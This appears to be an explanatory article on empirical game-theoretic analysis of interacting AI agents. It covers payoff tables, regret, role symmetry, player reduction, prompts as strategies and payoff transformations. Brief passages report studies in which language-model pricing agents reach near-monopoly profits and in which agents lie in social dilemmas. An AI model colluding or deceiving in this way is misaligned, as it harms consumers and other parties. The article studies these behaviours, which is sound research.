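# Empirical game-theoretic analysis of AI agents with different roles and payoffs

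## What empirical game-theoretic analysis is

Empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA) is a way of studying strategic interactions by simulation. An analyst chooses a few ways each participant might behave, simulates combinations of them, and averages what each participant earns in each one. These averages form a payoff table, which the analyst solves as a game using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Researchers have applied EGTA to auctions, financial markets, poker and cyber-security, and more recently to conversations between language models.

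### Why simulate

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function that gives every player a number for every combination of strategies. In complicated settings, the payoff function is usually unknown. Kiekintveld (2008), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Methods for Strategy Design and Analysis in Complex Games*, takes the example of RoboCup, a competition in which teams of robots play soccer. The rules fix every legal move and the objective, but nobody can be sure how two teams will fare against each other until they play, and every match takes time and resources. Payoffs are similarly hard to know in advance when agents converse, because the payoff of a pair of tactics depends on the conversation around them. *Game of Phones* (2026) therefore has language models play telephone scammers and the "baiters" who oppose them, and fills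 in its payoff table from the resulting exchanges.

In their survey of the field, *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) identify a weakness in each of two older approaches to the problem. Applied game theorists simplify a situation until the mathematics is tractable. This has taught them a great deal about markets and conflicts, but the features they leave out may be systematically the ones that are hard to write down. Agent-based modellers, who simulate populations of interacting agents, keep these complications, but they can produce almost any outcome by choosing how the agents behave, so a simulation alone gives little reason to expect one outcome over another. EGTA combines the simulator's environment with game theory's standard of rational choice.

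### A buyer and a seller

In a simple example, a seller describes some goods and can either be honest or overstate their quality. A buyer can verify the description, at some cost, or trust it. The numbers are illustrative; in a real study, each would be an average over many simulated deals. The buyer's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Seller is honest | Seller overstates |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer verifies** | 3, 2 | 2, 0 |
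| **Buyer trusts** | 4, 2 | −2, 5 |

Buyer and seller are *roles*, positions in the interaction that each have their own strategies and payoff function. A *strategy* is a complete way of playing a role, and a *profile* is one choice of strategy for every player, so this table has four profiles. A *best response* is a strategy that earns a player the most given the other players' strategies. The buyer's best response is to trust if the seller is honest (earning 4 rather than 3) and to verify if the seller overstates (2 rather than −2).

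A player's *regret* at a profile is the most that the player could gain by changing strategy alone. In symbols, write uᵢ(σ) for the payoff of player i at profile σ, and σ₋ᵢ for what everyone else does in that profile. The regret of player i is then

max uᵢ(s′, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ),

where the maximum runs over all the strategies s′ open to that player. The regret of the whole profile is the largest regret of any player in it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile with zero regret: nobody can do better by switching alone.

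None of the four profiles in the table passes that test. Suppose the buyer verifies and the seller is honest. The buyer is paying for checks but never finds a problem, so it gains 1 by trusting instead. Once the buyer trusts, the seller gains 3 by overstating. The buyer then gains 4 by verifying, and the seller gains 2 by returning to honesty. This restores the first profile, so the cycle repeats forever. The regrets of the four profiles, in that order, are 1, 3, 4 and 2.

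Equilibrium therefore needs *mixed strategies*, which are probability distributions over a player's strategies. (The strategies that a mixture plays with positive probability are its *support*, and a strategy played with certainty is a *pure* one.) Let the buyer verify with probability p. Honesty earns the seller 2 whatever the buyer does. Overstating earns 0 with probability p and 5 otherwise, or 5(1 − p) on average. If either option paid better, the seller would simply choose it, and the chase would start again. So the buyer has to leave the seller indifferent:

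5(1 − p) = 2, which gives p = 3/5.

The seller's mixture follows in the same way. If the seller overstates with probability q, verifying earns the buyer 3(1 − q) + 2q = 3 − q, while trusting earns 4(1 − q) − 2q = 4 − 6q. Setting these equal gives q = 1/5. In the game's only equilibrium, the buyer verifies three times in five and the seller overstates once in five. The buyer earns 2.8 on average and the seller earns 2. The buyer's mixture can represent a single buyer who randomises or a large population in which three buyers in five always verify.

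The pair could do better. If the buyer always trusted and the seller were always honest, the buyer would earn 4 and the seller would still earn 2. But this outcome is not an equilibrium, because a trusted seller gains 3 by overstating. The example is a *general-sum* game, since the two payoffs add up to 6 in one cell and 2 in another. In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

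Regret also measures how far a profile is from equilibrium. Suppose each player chooses an action by tossing a fair coin. The buyer then averages 1.75 and could get 2.5 by always verifying, a regret of 0.75. The seller averages 2.25 and could get 2.5 by always overstating, a regret of 0.25. The profile's regret is the larger of the two, 0.75. An *epsilon-Nash equilibrium* is a profile with regret of at most epsilon, so this one is a 0.75-Nash equilibrium. Analysts who work from simulations usually have to accept an epsilon-Nash equilibrium instead of an exact one.

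### Once round the loop

In practice the table grows in stages. The running example of Wellman and colleagues is an auction in which three bidders compete for three goods. The goods are sold one after another, each to the bidder with the highest sealed bid, who pays that amount. A full strategy must specify a bid for every possible set of private valuations and every history of earlier sales, and there are too many of these to list.

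The analyst first chooses a few strategies. Here, each strategy bids a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of the amount the next good would add to the value of the goods already won. Three bidders with three strategies each make 27 profiles, but only ten are distinct because the bidders are interchangeable. The analyst then simulates each distinct profile 10,000 times and averages the payoffs. When all three bidders use 0.3, for instance, each earns 51.5 on average.

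In this table, the profile where all three bidders play 0.3 is a Nash equilibrium because no bidder gains by switching alone. A bidder's payoff falls to 44.2 if they switch to 0.5 and to 28.9 if they switch to 0.7. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies. In other profiles, a bidder can gain a lot by switching. For example, when one bidder plays 0.3 and two play 0.7, either of the two high bidders would gain 14.2 by dropping to 0.3.

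The remaining steps are to test deviations to strategies outside the table and add any that succeed. The survey also simulated a bidder who uses 0.4 against two who use 0.3. That bidder earned 50.48, slightly less than 51.5, so the deviation is not profitable. A fraction below 0.3 might be, and it is an obvious candidate to test because 0.3 is the lowest in the table. When a new strategy earns more, the analyst adds it, simulates the new profiles and solves again, repeating the process until the search finds no profitable deviation or the computing budget runs out. Kiekintveld's version of the loop treats this extension as optional, and many studies stop after one round. Others automate it with policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that trains a new best response for each role on every pass.

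### Four games, from the real one to the estimate

In an empirical game-theoretic study, "the game" can mean any of four things. The *underlying game* is the real situation that the analyst wants to understand, such as a market with its buyers and sellers. The *base game* is the game that the simulator defines, with every strategy the simulator allows. The *restricted game* is the base game limited to a chosen finite set of strategies, with exact expected payoffs. The *empirical game* is the restricted game as estimated from a finite number of runs, and it is the only one of the four that the analyst works with directly.

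Errors can enter at each step between them. In the buyer and seller example, suppose the analyst had only a few runs of the case where a trusted seller overstates, and the seller's average payoff came out at 4 when the exact value is 5. The indifference condition becomes 4(1 − p) = 2, and the buyer's computed rate of verification falls from 3/5 to 1/2. This is sampling error, which more runs will correct.

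Running the simulator more times does not add a strategy that was left out of the restricted game. Suppose the simulator also lets the buyer insist on a warranty, which earns 3.5 against an honest seller and 1 against one who overstates. Against a seller who overstates one time in five, the warranty earns 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 3, while verifying and trusting both earn 2.8. The buyer would gain 0.2 by switching to the warranty, so the equilibrium has a regret of at least 0.2 in the base game, although its regret in the restricted game is zero.

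The gap between the base game and the underlying game is the hardest to measure, because it depends on what the simulator leaves out. For example, if the simulator doesn't model sellers' reputations or buyers' ability to walk away, running more simulations will not show how these affect the real game.

Papers use different names for these levels. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) calls the larger game of interest the "true game". Papers on AI agents often call the empirical game a "meta-game", as *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) does. In Kiekintveld's thesis, a "meta-game" is instead a game in which players choose *methods* for picking strategies from a noisy payoff table.

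### History

Wellman and colleagues trace the idea of a game over a deliberately limited set of strategies to work by Armantier and colleagues in 2000. *Market protocols for decentralized supply chain formation*, Walsh's 2001 doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, is the earliest published case they could find of a game estimated by simulating such strategies. Walsh simulated agents whose auction bids determined whether a supply chain formed and who took part, and looked for approximate equilibria among their bidding strategies. In 2002, Walsh and a group at IBM published a study of pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies. It was the first to argue explicitly for equilibrium analysis of games built from simulation. The name came soon afterwards, and *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, 2006) presented the approach as a way to connect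 game theory and simulation. *A Hybrid Simulation-based Duopoly Game Framework for Analysis of Supply Chain* (2020) summarises the last of Wellman's steps as solving the estimated game and judging the solution against the original game with its full strategy sets. Much of the Michigan group's material came from the Trading Agent Competition, a series of market tournaments for software agents. One of the group's analyses helped to explain why the 2003 supply-chain contest was prone to ruinous price cutting.

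A separate branch grew out of evolutionary game theory, which treats strategies as populations that grow or shrink with their success. Around the turn of the century, several researchers showed that simple reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and reward, are formally related to *replicator dynamics*, the equations in which a strategy's share of the population rises when it earns more than the average. Groups at Maastricht and elsewhere used this link to study poker and double auctions. Tuyls and colleagues later brought this work to DeepMind, where they used EGTA to evaluate learning systems for Go, Capture the Flag and StarCraft. PSRO, developed at DeepMind in 2017, combined the loop with deep reinforcement learning and drew many more researchers to EGTA. Wellman and colleagues expect large pretrained models to speed up this growth again, because an analyst can query such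 a model to build a game.

### How roles can differ

In the auction above, every bidder had the same strategies and the same payoff function, so one set of numbers described all three. Such a game is *symmetric*. A game between buyers and sellers is not symmetric, but it can be *role-symmetric*, which means that the players within each role are interchangeable while the roles may differ in several ways.

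Two roles may have no strategies in common. The seller can't choose "verify", for example, and a table can't show a seller's strategy played against itself. Roles can also share the same strategies but want different things. In a standard example, two friends each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Both want to go together, but one earns 3 if they both choose Bach and 2 if they both choose Stravinsky, while the other's payoffs are reversed. Roles can also have aims that differ more than this. In 2021, Wang and colleagues solved 36 versions of a simulated financial market, covering 18 market conditions with and without a manipulator. They compared the solutions to estimate how the manipulator's presence affected the accuracy of prices and the traders' welfare.

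Players also differ in what they know. A seller usually knows the quality of the goods, while a buyer knows only the description. Game theorists call a player's private information its *type*. A strategy must then be a rule for what to do with every type the player might have, just as a poker player needs a plan for every hand.

The number of players in each role determines the size of the payoff table and can change the solution. With ten buyers and two sellers, each with two strategies, the table has 4,096 profiles if it records which player uses which strategy, but only 33 if it records how many players in each role use each strategy. In a five-bidder version of the survey's auction, with the same three strategies, each bidder earns 37.6 when all use 0.3, but one who switches to 0.5 earns 39.2, so the equilibrium of the three-bidder game is no longer an equilibrium.

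Finally, the agents may differ in capability, which the rules of the game do not show. *When Agents Lie* (2026) had different language models play together in games such as the diner's dilemma, where a group splits a restaurant bill evenly and each member is tempted to order the expensive dish. In one arrangement, Claude averaged 5.99 as the minority among Llama agents, 4.04 more than the majority. Llama averaged 0.02 as the minority among Claude agents, 2.60 less than the majority. There was practically no gap between Claude and GPT. Skill is one explanation, but a more cooperative disposition in Llama would produce the same pattern. The agents' positions also mattered. Llama among GPT agents trailed by 1.55 in one position and led by 2.85 in another.

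## Turning AI agents into players: roles and strategies

Before running any simulation, an analyst has to group interchangeable agents into roles and decide which strategies each agent can choose from. The grouping determines the size of the payoff table, and what its entries mean depends on the strategies chosen.

### Role symmetry

Cassell (2014), in *Scaling Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, defines a role-symmetric game. Each player has exactly one role, and all players in a role have the same set of strategies. If two players in the same role swap strategies, their payoffs also swap and everyone else's payoff stays the same. A player's payoff therefore depends only on its role, its own strategy, and how many players in each role use each strategy.

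A role-symmetric game with a single role is fully symmetric, like the auction with three identical bidders. When every player has its own role, there are no players to swap within a role, so any game satisfies the condition. We can therefore treat any game as role-symmetric, but this saves work only when some players are interchangeable.

Players can fail to be interchangeable for reasons that are easy to miss, such as their position in the game. In *When Agents Lie*, Llama's results depended on its position as well as on its opponents. An analyst can either give each position its own role or make the expected payoffs equal again by assigning positions at random in every run. Players in a role can have private information and still be interchangeable, as long as they all draw their types from the same distribution.

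### Counting profiles

A market might have seven buyers and four sellers. Each buyer can verify the seller's description, trust it, insist on a warranty or haggle. Each seller can be honest, overstate the quality or say nothing about it. A table recording every individual's choice would have 4⁷ × 3⁴ = 1,327,104 profiles.

Under role symmetry only the counts matter. To count the ways seven buyers can divide among four strategies, write the buyers as dots and separate the strategies with bars. The string •••|••||•• stands for three buyers who verify, two who trust, none who insists on a warranty and two who haggle. Every such string has seven dots and three bars, and choosing which seven of the ten positions hold dots determines it completely. There are C(10, 7) = 120 such choices. With n_r players and S_r strategies in role r, the same argument gives C(n_r + S_r − 1, n_r) possibilities for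 that role, and the number of profiles in the whole game is the product over roles:

∏ᵣ C(n_r + S_r − 1, n_r).

The four sellers have C(6, 4) = 15 possible combinations of strategies, so the market has 120 × 15 = 1,800 profiles. If each profile needs 1,000 one-second runs, simulating them all takes three weeks instead of 42 years.

Adding a role makes the table bigger. Suppose one of the seven buyers is a reseller with the same four strategies but a different payoff function. The roles now have six, one and four players, and the count rises to 84 × 4 × 15 = 5,040.

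Analysts store these profiles in a *heuristic payoff table*, a name that Walsh and the IBM group introduced in 2002. Each row describes one profile, listing how many players use each strategy and then the average payoff to those players, which is left blank if nobody uses the strategy. In the three-bidder auction of Wellman and colleagues, the row for two bidders at 0.3 and one at 0.7 has the counts 2, 0, 1 and the payoffs 39.8, blank, 28.9. A row for the market has seven counts, four for buyer strategies and three for seller strategies, and up to seven payoffs. The full table contains 8,640 payoffs. A table that listed each player separately would need eleven payoffs for every profile, or about 14.6 million in total.

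### Reducing the number of players

Even 1,800 profiles can be too many when every run is a long conversation. In *Approximate strategic reasoning through hierarchical reduction of large symmetric games*, Wellman, Reeves and colleagues (2005) faced a harder case from the Trading Agent Competition. Eight agents with 35 candidate strategies make 118 million profiles, and a reliable estimate of each took about two hours. They used *player reduction*, which means analysing a game with fewer players, each standing for several of the original ones. With 35 strategies, four players make 73,815 profiles and two players make 630.

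When the game has several roles, the analyst reduces the number of players in each role separately and can use a different proportion for each. Cassell's example is a model of the mortgage market. One bank's lending policy probably affects the outcome more than one home buyer's choices do, so the analyst might combine the home buyers into large groups and barely group the banks.

Suppose the analyst reduces the market to three buyers and two sellers. In *hierarchical reduction*, the 2005 paper's method, each reduced player chooses a strategy for an equal block of real players. A reduced seller stands for two real sellers and a reduced buyer for 7/3 real buyers, which the analyst has to round. The reduced game has 20 × 6 = 120 profiles. The method assumes that payoffs change smoothly with the number of players using a strategy, so leaving out some of those numbers loses little accuracy.

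Its weakness is that a whole block changes strategy together, whereas regret measures what one player could gain by changing alone. Wellman, Reeves and colleagues worked out the effect in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, and each bidder bids a fixed fraction of a private value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With four bidders, the equilibrium fraction is 3/4. Reducing the four bidders to two blocks gives 2/3, which is too low but much closer than the 1/2 for an auction with only two bidders. Reducing them to a single block gives zero, because a block with no rivals has no reason to bid anything.

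Ficici, Parkes and Pfeffer (2008), in *Learning and Solving Many-Player Games through a Cluster-Based Representation*, addressed this problem with the *twins reduction*, which keeps two players per role. Each counts as a single real player and treats its twin as everyone else in the role. A deviation then moves one real player, as it should. However, no more than two strategies per role ever appear together. *Deviation-preserving reduction*, which Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2012), in *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*, proposed, extends the idea to more players. If a role has n real players and m reduced ones, each reduced player counts as one real player and sees each of the others in its role as (n − 1)/(m − 1). Players in another role, with n′ real and m′ reduced players, count as n′/m′ each. For the market with three reduced buyers and two reduced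 sellers, this gives:

| Whose payoff | The player itself | Each other player in its role | Each player in the other role |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer's | 1 buyer | 3 buyers | 2 sellers |
| A seller's | 1 seller | 3 sellers | 7/3 buyers |

Wiedenbeck and Wellman round fractional counts down and assign the leftover players, one each, to the strategies listed first. If the three buyers in the reduced game all choose different strategies, the seven buyers in the full game split 3, 2 and 2.

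Suppose that, in the reduced profile, one buyer verifies and two trust, while one seller is honest and one overstates. The analyst finds each payoff from a different simulation. The verifying buyer's payoff comes from simulating one buyer who verifies and six who trust, with two honest sellers and two who overstate. A trusting buyer's payoff comes from a simulation with four buyers who trust and three who verify. The honest seller's payoff comes from a simulation with one honest seller, three who overstate, three buyers who verify and four who trust. The overstating seller's payoff comes from a simulation with three honest sellers and one who overstates. Because the payoffs need separate simulations, the whole reduction uses 390 of the real market's 1,800 profiles, compared with 120 for the hierarchical reduction.

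This extra work lets the method find some equilibria exactly. For example, if all buyers trust and all sellers are honest, the reduced game contains the true payoffs of that profile and of every deviation by a single player. The profile is therefore an equilibrium of the reduced game if and only if it is an equilibrium of the full game. The same holds for any profile in which all players in each role play the same pure strategy.

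Mixed equilibria have no such guarantee. Wiedenbeck and Wellman reduced games with twelve players and six strategies, and measured how far the resulting equilibrium mixtures were from those of the full games, on a scale from 0 to about 1.41. In random congestion games, where players compete for shared facilities, reducing to three players gave an average distance of 0.039 with their method and 0.141 with the hierarchical one. In a simulated game about whom to extend credit to, the distances were 0.690 and 0.764, so both methods gave poor approximations. When that game was reduced to six players instead, the hierarchical method did better, at 0.467 against 0.564. All these games had a single role.

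Reduction fails when payoffs change abruptly at a count that the reduced game skips. Suppose a regulator fines sellers for overstating, but only when at least a certain number of them do it. In the reduced market, a seller who overstates faces one other seller, who stands for three. The analyst therefore simulates the payoff to overstating only when one seller does it or when all four do. The sellers' payoffs in the reduced game are the same whether the fines start at two, three or four sellers, although the real incentives differ. Roles with few players are especially prone to this error because each player is a large part of the total.

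The usual safeguard is to treat an equilibrium of the reduced game as a candidate and simulate deviations from it in the full game. Wellman and colleagues note that this takes little simulation when the equilibrium uses few strategies. They report that Brinkman (2018) did something similar for financial markets with up to 216 agents, reduced to four or six players, and found that the added regret was small relative to the variability of the model. *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games* (Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck, 2019) avoids reducing the number of players by training neural networks on a small fraction of the profiles to predict each strategy's payoff against any mixture.

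### What counts as a strategy

Formally, a strategy is a function from everything the player knows at some moment, including its private information and the history so far, to an action or a probability distribution over actions. A seller's strategy, for example, must produce a next message for every possible quality of the goods and every possible conversation with a buyer. An analyst can obtain such a function from an AI agent in several ways.

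The oldest option is a hand-written heuristic, often with an adjustable number, like the bidding fraction in the auction. Heuristics can also combine several rules. In Cassell's study of wireless networks, one rule determined which access points would carry a user's traffic, another determined which ones to test for congestion, and each pair of such rules was a strategy. More generally, any program that returns an output for every input is a strategy, including one that a language model wrote beforehand.

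A trained policy is also a strategy once training has stopped. Wellman and colleagues describe an empirical game whose 56 strategies were snapshots of the chess program AlphaZero from different stages of its training. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes SPIRAL, a method in which two language-model agents improve by playing zero-sum language games against each other over many turns. The analyst has to freeze such an agent before putting it in a payoff table, because if it kept learning between runs, its average payoff would combine the payoffs of several different strategies.

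With language models that are already trained, the analyst can vary the prompt and hold the model fixed, or vary the model, as *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) does in a game where each player picks from a portfolio of models and pays to run them. Either way, the strategy is the whole configuration, including the model, prompt, tools and sampling settings, so the same prompt given to two models counts as two strategies.

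The choice between these options should depend on what the real decision-maker can change. A company that rents a model can rewrite the prompt but can't retrain the model. If the table contains only prompts, zero regret means that the company can't gain by switching to another of those prompts, though a different model might still earn more.

Some studies instead classify each turn of a conversation by its tactic. In a scam call like those *Game of Phones* simulates, a caller might build rapport, then claim that something is urgent, then ask for money. These tactics are actions within a strategy, and a full strategy would specify which one to use after every possible history of the call.

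Treating tactics as strategies can produce false conclusions about regret. Suppose that claiming urgency works 60% of the time after the caller has built rapport and 10% of the time otherwise, and that 90% of the simulated callers' urgency claims come after rapport. The average success rate in the table is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%. But a caller who claimed urgency on every turn would never build rapport, and would succeed only 10% of the time. The 55% depends on the policy that chose when to claim urgency. An analyst can avoid this error by treating a whole policy as the strategy, such as "build rapport for three turns, then claim urgency", and simulating complete calls with it. A table of tactics is sound if the interaction lasts only one turn, or if every run starts from the same point in the conversation and the play afterwards is fixed.

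### Equilibrium between prompts

Zhu (2025), in *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*, gives a formal definition of a game in which the strategies are prompts. There are two players, an attacker A and a defender D, and each has a fixed language model. The attacker picks a prompt x from a set X. Given x and the attacker's private information, the model produces a probability distribution over actions. The defender does the same with a prompt y from a set Y. Write U_A(x, y) and U_D(x, y) for the expected payoffs that result. A pair of prompts (x\*, y\*) is an *LLM-Nash equilibrium* if

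U_A(x\*, y\*) ≥ U_A(x, y\*) for every x in X, and U_D(x\*, y\*) ≥ U_D(x\*, y) for every y in Y.

In other words, neither player can gain by switching to another available prompt. If both sets of prompts are finite, they define an ordinary restricted game. It may have no equilibrium in which each player uses a single prompt, but it always has one if the players can randomise over prompts.

An equilibrium over prompts differs from an ordinary equilibrium because prompts can't necessarily produce every behaviour. Zhu proves that, against a fixed opponent, a player who can choose any distribution over actions does at least as well as one who must use prompts, since the first player can also choose any distribution that a prompt can produce.

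The buyer and seller from the first section show how much this can matter. Suppose the buyer's model is cautious by training and verifies 90% of the time when prompted to be careful, but still 70% of the time when prompted to relax. The seller's model does exactly what it is prompted to do, which is either to be honest or to overstate. Overstating earns the seller 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 against the relaxed buyer and less against the careful one, while honesty always earns 2, so the seller chooses honesty. Against an honest seller, the relaxed prompt earns the buyer 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3, and the careful one earns 3.1. In the only equilibrium, the buyer uses the relaxed prompt and the seller uses the honest one.

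This is not an equilibrium of the original game, because a buyer facing an honest seller would gain 0.7 by always trusting. Yet the buyer earns 3.3 here, compared with 2.8 in the original equilibrium. A model that can't stop checking is in effect committed to checking, and the seller responds to that. More generally, Zhu notes that having a wider range of behaviours never hurts a player against a fixed opponent, but can when the opponent adapts.

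Prompts are also harder to explore than numerical settings. In the auction, Wellman and colleagues could predict the payoff of bidding 0.4 against two bidders at 0.3 by averaging the payoffs of bidding 0.3 and 0.5. The prediction was 47.85, compared with 50.48 in simulation. Prompts have no natural ordering, and a small change of wording can change behaviour greatly, a problem that Zhu calls "prompt instability" in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025). An analyst therefore can't assume that a paraphrase of a tested prompt would get about the same payoff.

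### When one model advises several roles

So far each player has made its own choice and received its own payoff, but this assumption is doubtful when one model advises both the buyer and the seller. Suppose the model's provider chose the advice for both sides of every deal to maximize their combined payoff. In the table from the first section, the payoffs add up to 6 when the buyer trusts an honest seller, and to 5, 3 or 2 in the other cells. The provider would therefore tell buyers to trust and sellers to be honest, an outcome that two independent players could not sustain.

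Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, work out the general theory. A large population of clients plays many copies of a base game at once, with one client in each role of each copy. Every client follows the instructions of one of several providers, without knowing who advises the others. A provider's payoff is the total that its clients earn. The providers are thus players in a game of their own, which Shaki and colleagues call a meta-game. (It is a different thing from the estimated payoff table that other papers call by that name.)

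If every provider advises clients in only one role, the equilibria of the one-shot meta-game lead to the same overall behaviour as the equilibria of the base game. A provider that advises only buyers never has two clients in the same deal, so it can only help each buyer by recommending a best response, which the buyer would have chosen anyway. This holds however few providers there are, so a market in which one model advises all the buyers and another advises all the sellers has the same equilibria as a market of independent traders.

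New equilibria can appear when one provider advises players in several roles. Shaki and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets −2 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. Independent players both defect. But if one provider advises 90% of the clients in each role and another advises the remaining 10%, the only equilibrium is for the large provider to tell its clients to cooperate and the small one to tell its clients to defect. The large provider's clients mostly meet each other, so telling them to defect would mostly hurt its own clients. They average 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3. The small provider's clients mostly meet cooperators and average −0.4. Both groups do better than independent players, who get −4, but the large provider's clients do worse than the small provider's.

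A provider's larger size can also help its clients. In a second game, three players each choose 0 or 1, and those in the majority share a prize. The clients of the larger of two providers earn more in every equilibrium. In a third game, ten players each choose a number from 1 to 100. Any group of exactly four who choose the same number wins a prize of 100, and two such groups share it. One provider advises five players, another four, and a third one. In the equilibrium that Shaki and colleagues construct, their clients average 9.998, 12.25 and 0 respectively. The provider with five clients can put only four of them in a winning group, so the fifth lowers the average.

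When the providers play repeatedly, many more outcomes become possible. Shaki and colleagues prove a *folk theorem* for this repeated game. If the providers care enough about the future, they can come close to any achievable set of payoffs that gives each provider more than the others could limit it to. They can sustain this in an epsilon-Nash equilibrium because the others can punish a provider that deviates.

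Providers observe what clients do but not who advised them, so it is difficult to identify which provider has deviated. In the proof, the providers come under review one at a time. The provider under review occasionally makes a test move at a secret, random time. Providers know how many clients each one advises, so they can calculate the largest shift in client behaviour that the provider under review could cause alone. If a shift is larger than that, another provider has deviated, and the review moves on to the next provider. If shifts occur much more often than the tests should cause them, the others punish the provider under review.

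These results are theoretical. They assume that clients obey and do not switch providers, and that a provider maximises its clients' total payoff. Shaki and colleagues say that developers today typically optimise models to be useful to each individual user, and they present the theory as a description of a possible future.

The number of players in a payoff table therefore depends on who controls what. Two copies of a model that negotiate under prompts from two competing companies are two players, even though they have the same weights. Their behaviour may still be correlated, and Zhu suggests that such games may need an equilibrium concept that allows for this. Retraining the model would change both copies at once. To test whether the developer would gain from retraining, the analyst has to change the strategy in both roles together and add up the payoffs the developer cares about, rather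 than calculate the regret of a single buyer or seller.

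## Assigning payoffs to roles with different aims

A simulated run produces a record, such as a transcript, a sale price or a list of compromised servers. To turn this record into an entry in the payoff table, the analyst needs a payoff function for each role that assigns a number to every possible record. These numbers represent what the analyst assumes each role wants, but the agents may be pursuing something else. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), for instance, language-model agents that could cooperate also took the other agents' payoffs into account.

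### Where the numbers come from

Money is the simplest source of payoffs, because a simulated market already calculates it. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), language models set prices for two competing firms, and the payoffs are profits averaged over 40 runs. Profits also have natural benchmarks. In this market, a firm earns 0.22 under full competition and 0.34 under monopoly pricing. With the most profitable pair of strategies, each firm earned 0.31, three quarters of the way from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit.

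Other payoffs come from the outcome of a task. In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) had pairs of language models schedule meetings and trade fruit. In the meeting game, each player had a private value for each day of the week and earned its value for the agreed day, or zero if the two players did not agree. In the fruit game, each player earned the change in its basket's value after trading, by its own valuations. Both players can gain from a trade if they value the fruit differently.

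Gemp and colleagues used another language model to work out from the conversation what the players had agreed. In a third game, a debate, the judging model scored each argument 0 or 1. They tested two judges on thousands of short negotiations with known payoffs. In the fruit game, the smaller judge got the sign of the payoff wrong 46% of the time and the larger one 2%. In the meeting game, the error rates were 42% and 12%, although the larger judge did worse than the smaller one on meetings that the players had agreed to.

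In one negotiation, the larger judge scored a trade that never happened. John offered Elroy three kiwis for an apple, and Elroy asked for four. They had not yet agreed, so both payoffs should have been zero, but the judge invented a trade in which Elroy gave six kiwis for four blueberries. It also used John's value of 1 per blueberry instead of Elroy's 3, which gave Elroy a payoff of −2. With Elroy's own values, the invented trade would have been worth 6. More runs won't remove errors like this if the judge keeps making them. Such errors can also favour particular strategies. For example, a judge that credits unfinished negotiations with profitable trades makes stalling look better than it is.

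Some aims have no natural unit, so the analyst has to build a formula for them, as *Game of Phones* does when it weighs the card details a scammer obtains against the time spent on the call. The analyst may also have to estimate some costs. Suppose a buyer's payoff is the value of the goods minus the price, the bill for running the model, and ten cents for each minute of negotiation. The bill is known, but the ten cents is an estimate of what the buyer's time is worth. If long negotiations also tie up the seller, the seller's payoff needs its own deduction for time, which may be quite different.

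### Changes that preserve the equilibria

With payoffs from such different sources, the buyer's might be in dollars and the seller's in points. Nash equilibrium does not require a common unit. Take any player i and replace its payoff uᵢ with

vᵢ(s) = a·uᵢ(s) + c(s₋ᵢ),

where a is a positive constant and c is any amount that depends only on what the others do. The new game has exactly the same Nash equilibria as the old one.

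To prove this, suppose the others play σ₋ᵢ, which may be mixed. Under the new payoffs, any strategy s′ earns player i an average of a·uᵢ(s′, σ₋ᵢ) + C, where C is the average of c over the others' choices. Player i gets the same C whichever strategy it uses, so C cancels when we calculate the gain from switching:

vᵢ(s′, σ₋ᵢ) − vᵢ(σ) = a·[uᵢ(s′, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)].

The change therefore multiplies every gain from switching by a, which multiplies the player's regret by a too. Since a is positive, the new regret is zero exactly when the old one is. The same argument works for every player, each with its own a and c.

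In the buyer and seller example, suppose a platform pays the seller 2 whenever the buyer verifies. If the buyer verifies with probability p, the seller earns 2 + 2p by being honest and 5(1 − p) + 2p by overstating. The 2p cancels, so the seller is still indifferent at p = 3/5. If the platform instead paid the seller 2 for being honest, the payment would not cancel, because it depends on the seller's own choice. The seller would then be indifferent when 5(1 − p) = 4, so the buyer would verify with probability 1/5.

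In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, Tewolde (2021) proves that no other rule for changing payoffs one at a time preserves the equilibria of every game. Keeping each player's outcomes in the same order is not enough. If overstating to a trusting buyer earned the seller 3 instead of 5, the seller would rank the outcomes as before, but the buyer would verify 1/3 of the time instead of 3/5. An analyst who caps large payoffs or converts dollars into a five-point rating therefore usually changes the game.

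The result applies to a finished payoff table. If the agents read their payoffs in a prompt, changing the numbers may change how they behave, and the analyst would have to rerun the simulations. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes a test for this, in which language models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with every payoff multiplied by a constant such as 0.1.

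### Comparing roles

Total welfare, the sum of everyone's payoffs, does depend on the scale and on the added amounts. In the original example, the total peaks at 6 when the buyer trusts an honest seller. Once the platform pays the seller 2 for each verification, the total peaks at 7 when the buyer verifies an honest seller. A provider that advised both sides and maximised their combined payoff would therefore change its advice, although the equilibrium between independent players is unchanged. Multiplying the seller's payoffs by 100 would make the total depend almost entirely on the seller's payoffs. Adding payoffs makes sense only if the analyst can defend a common unit, and even with money this means counting a dollar equally for both roles.

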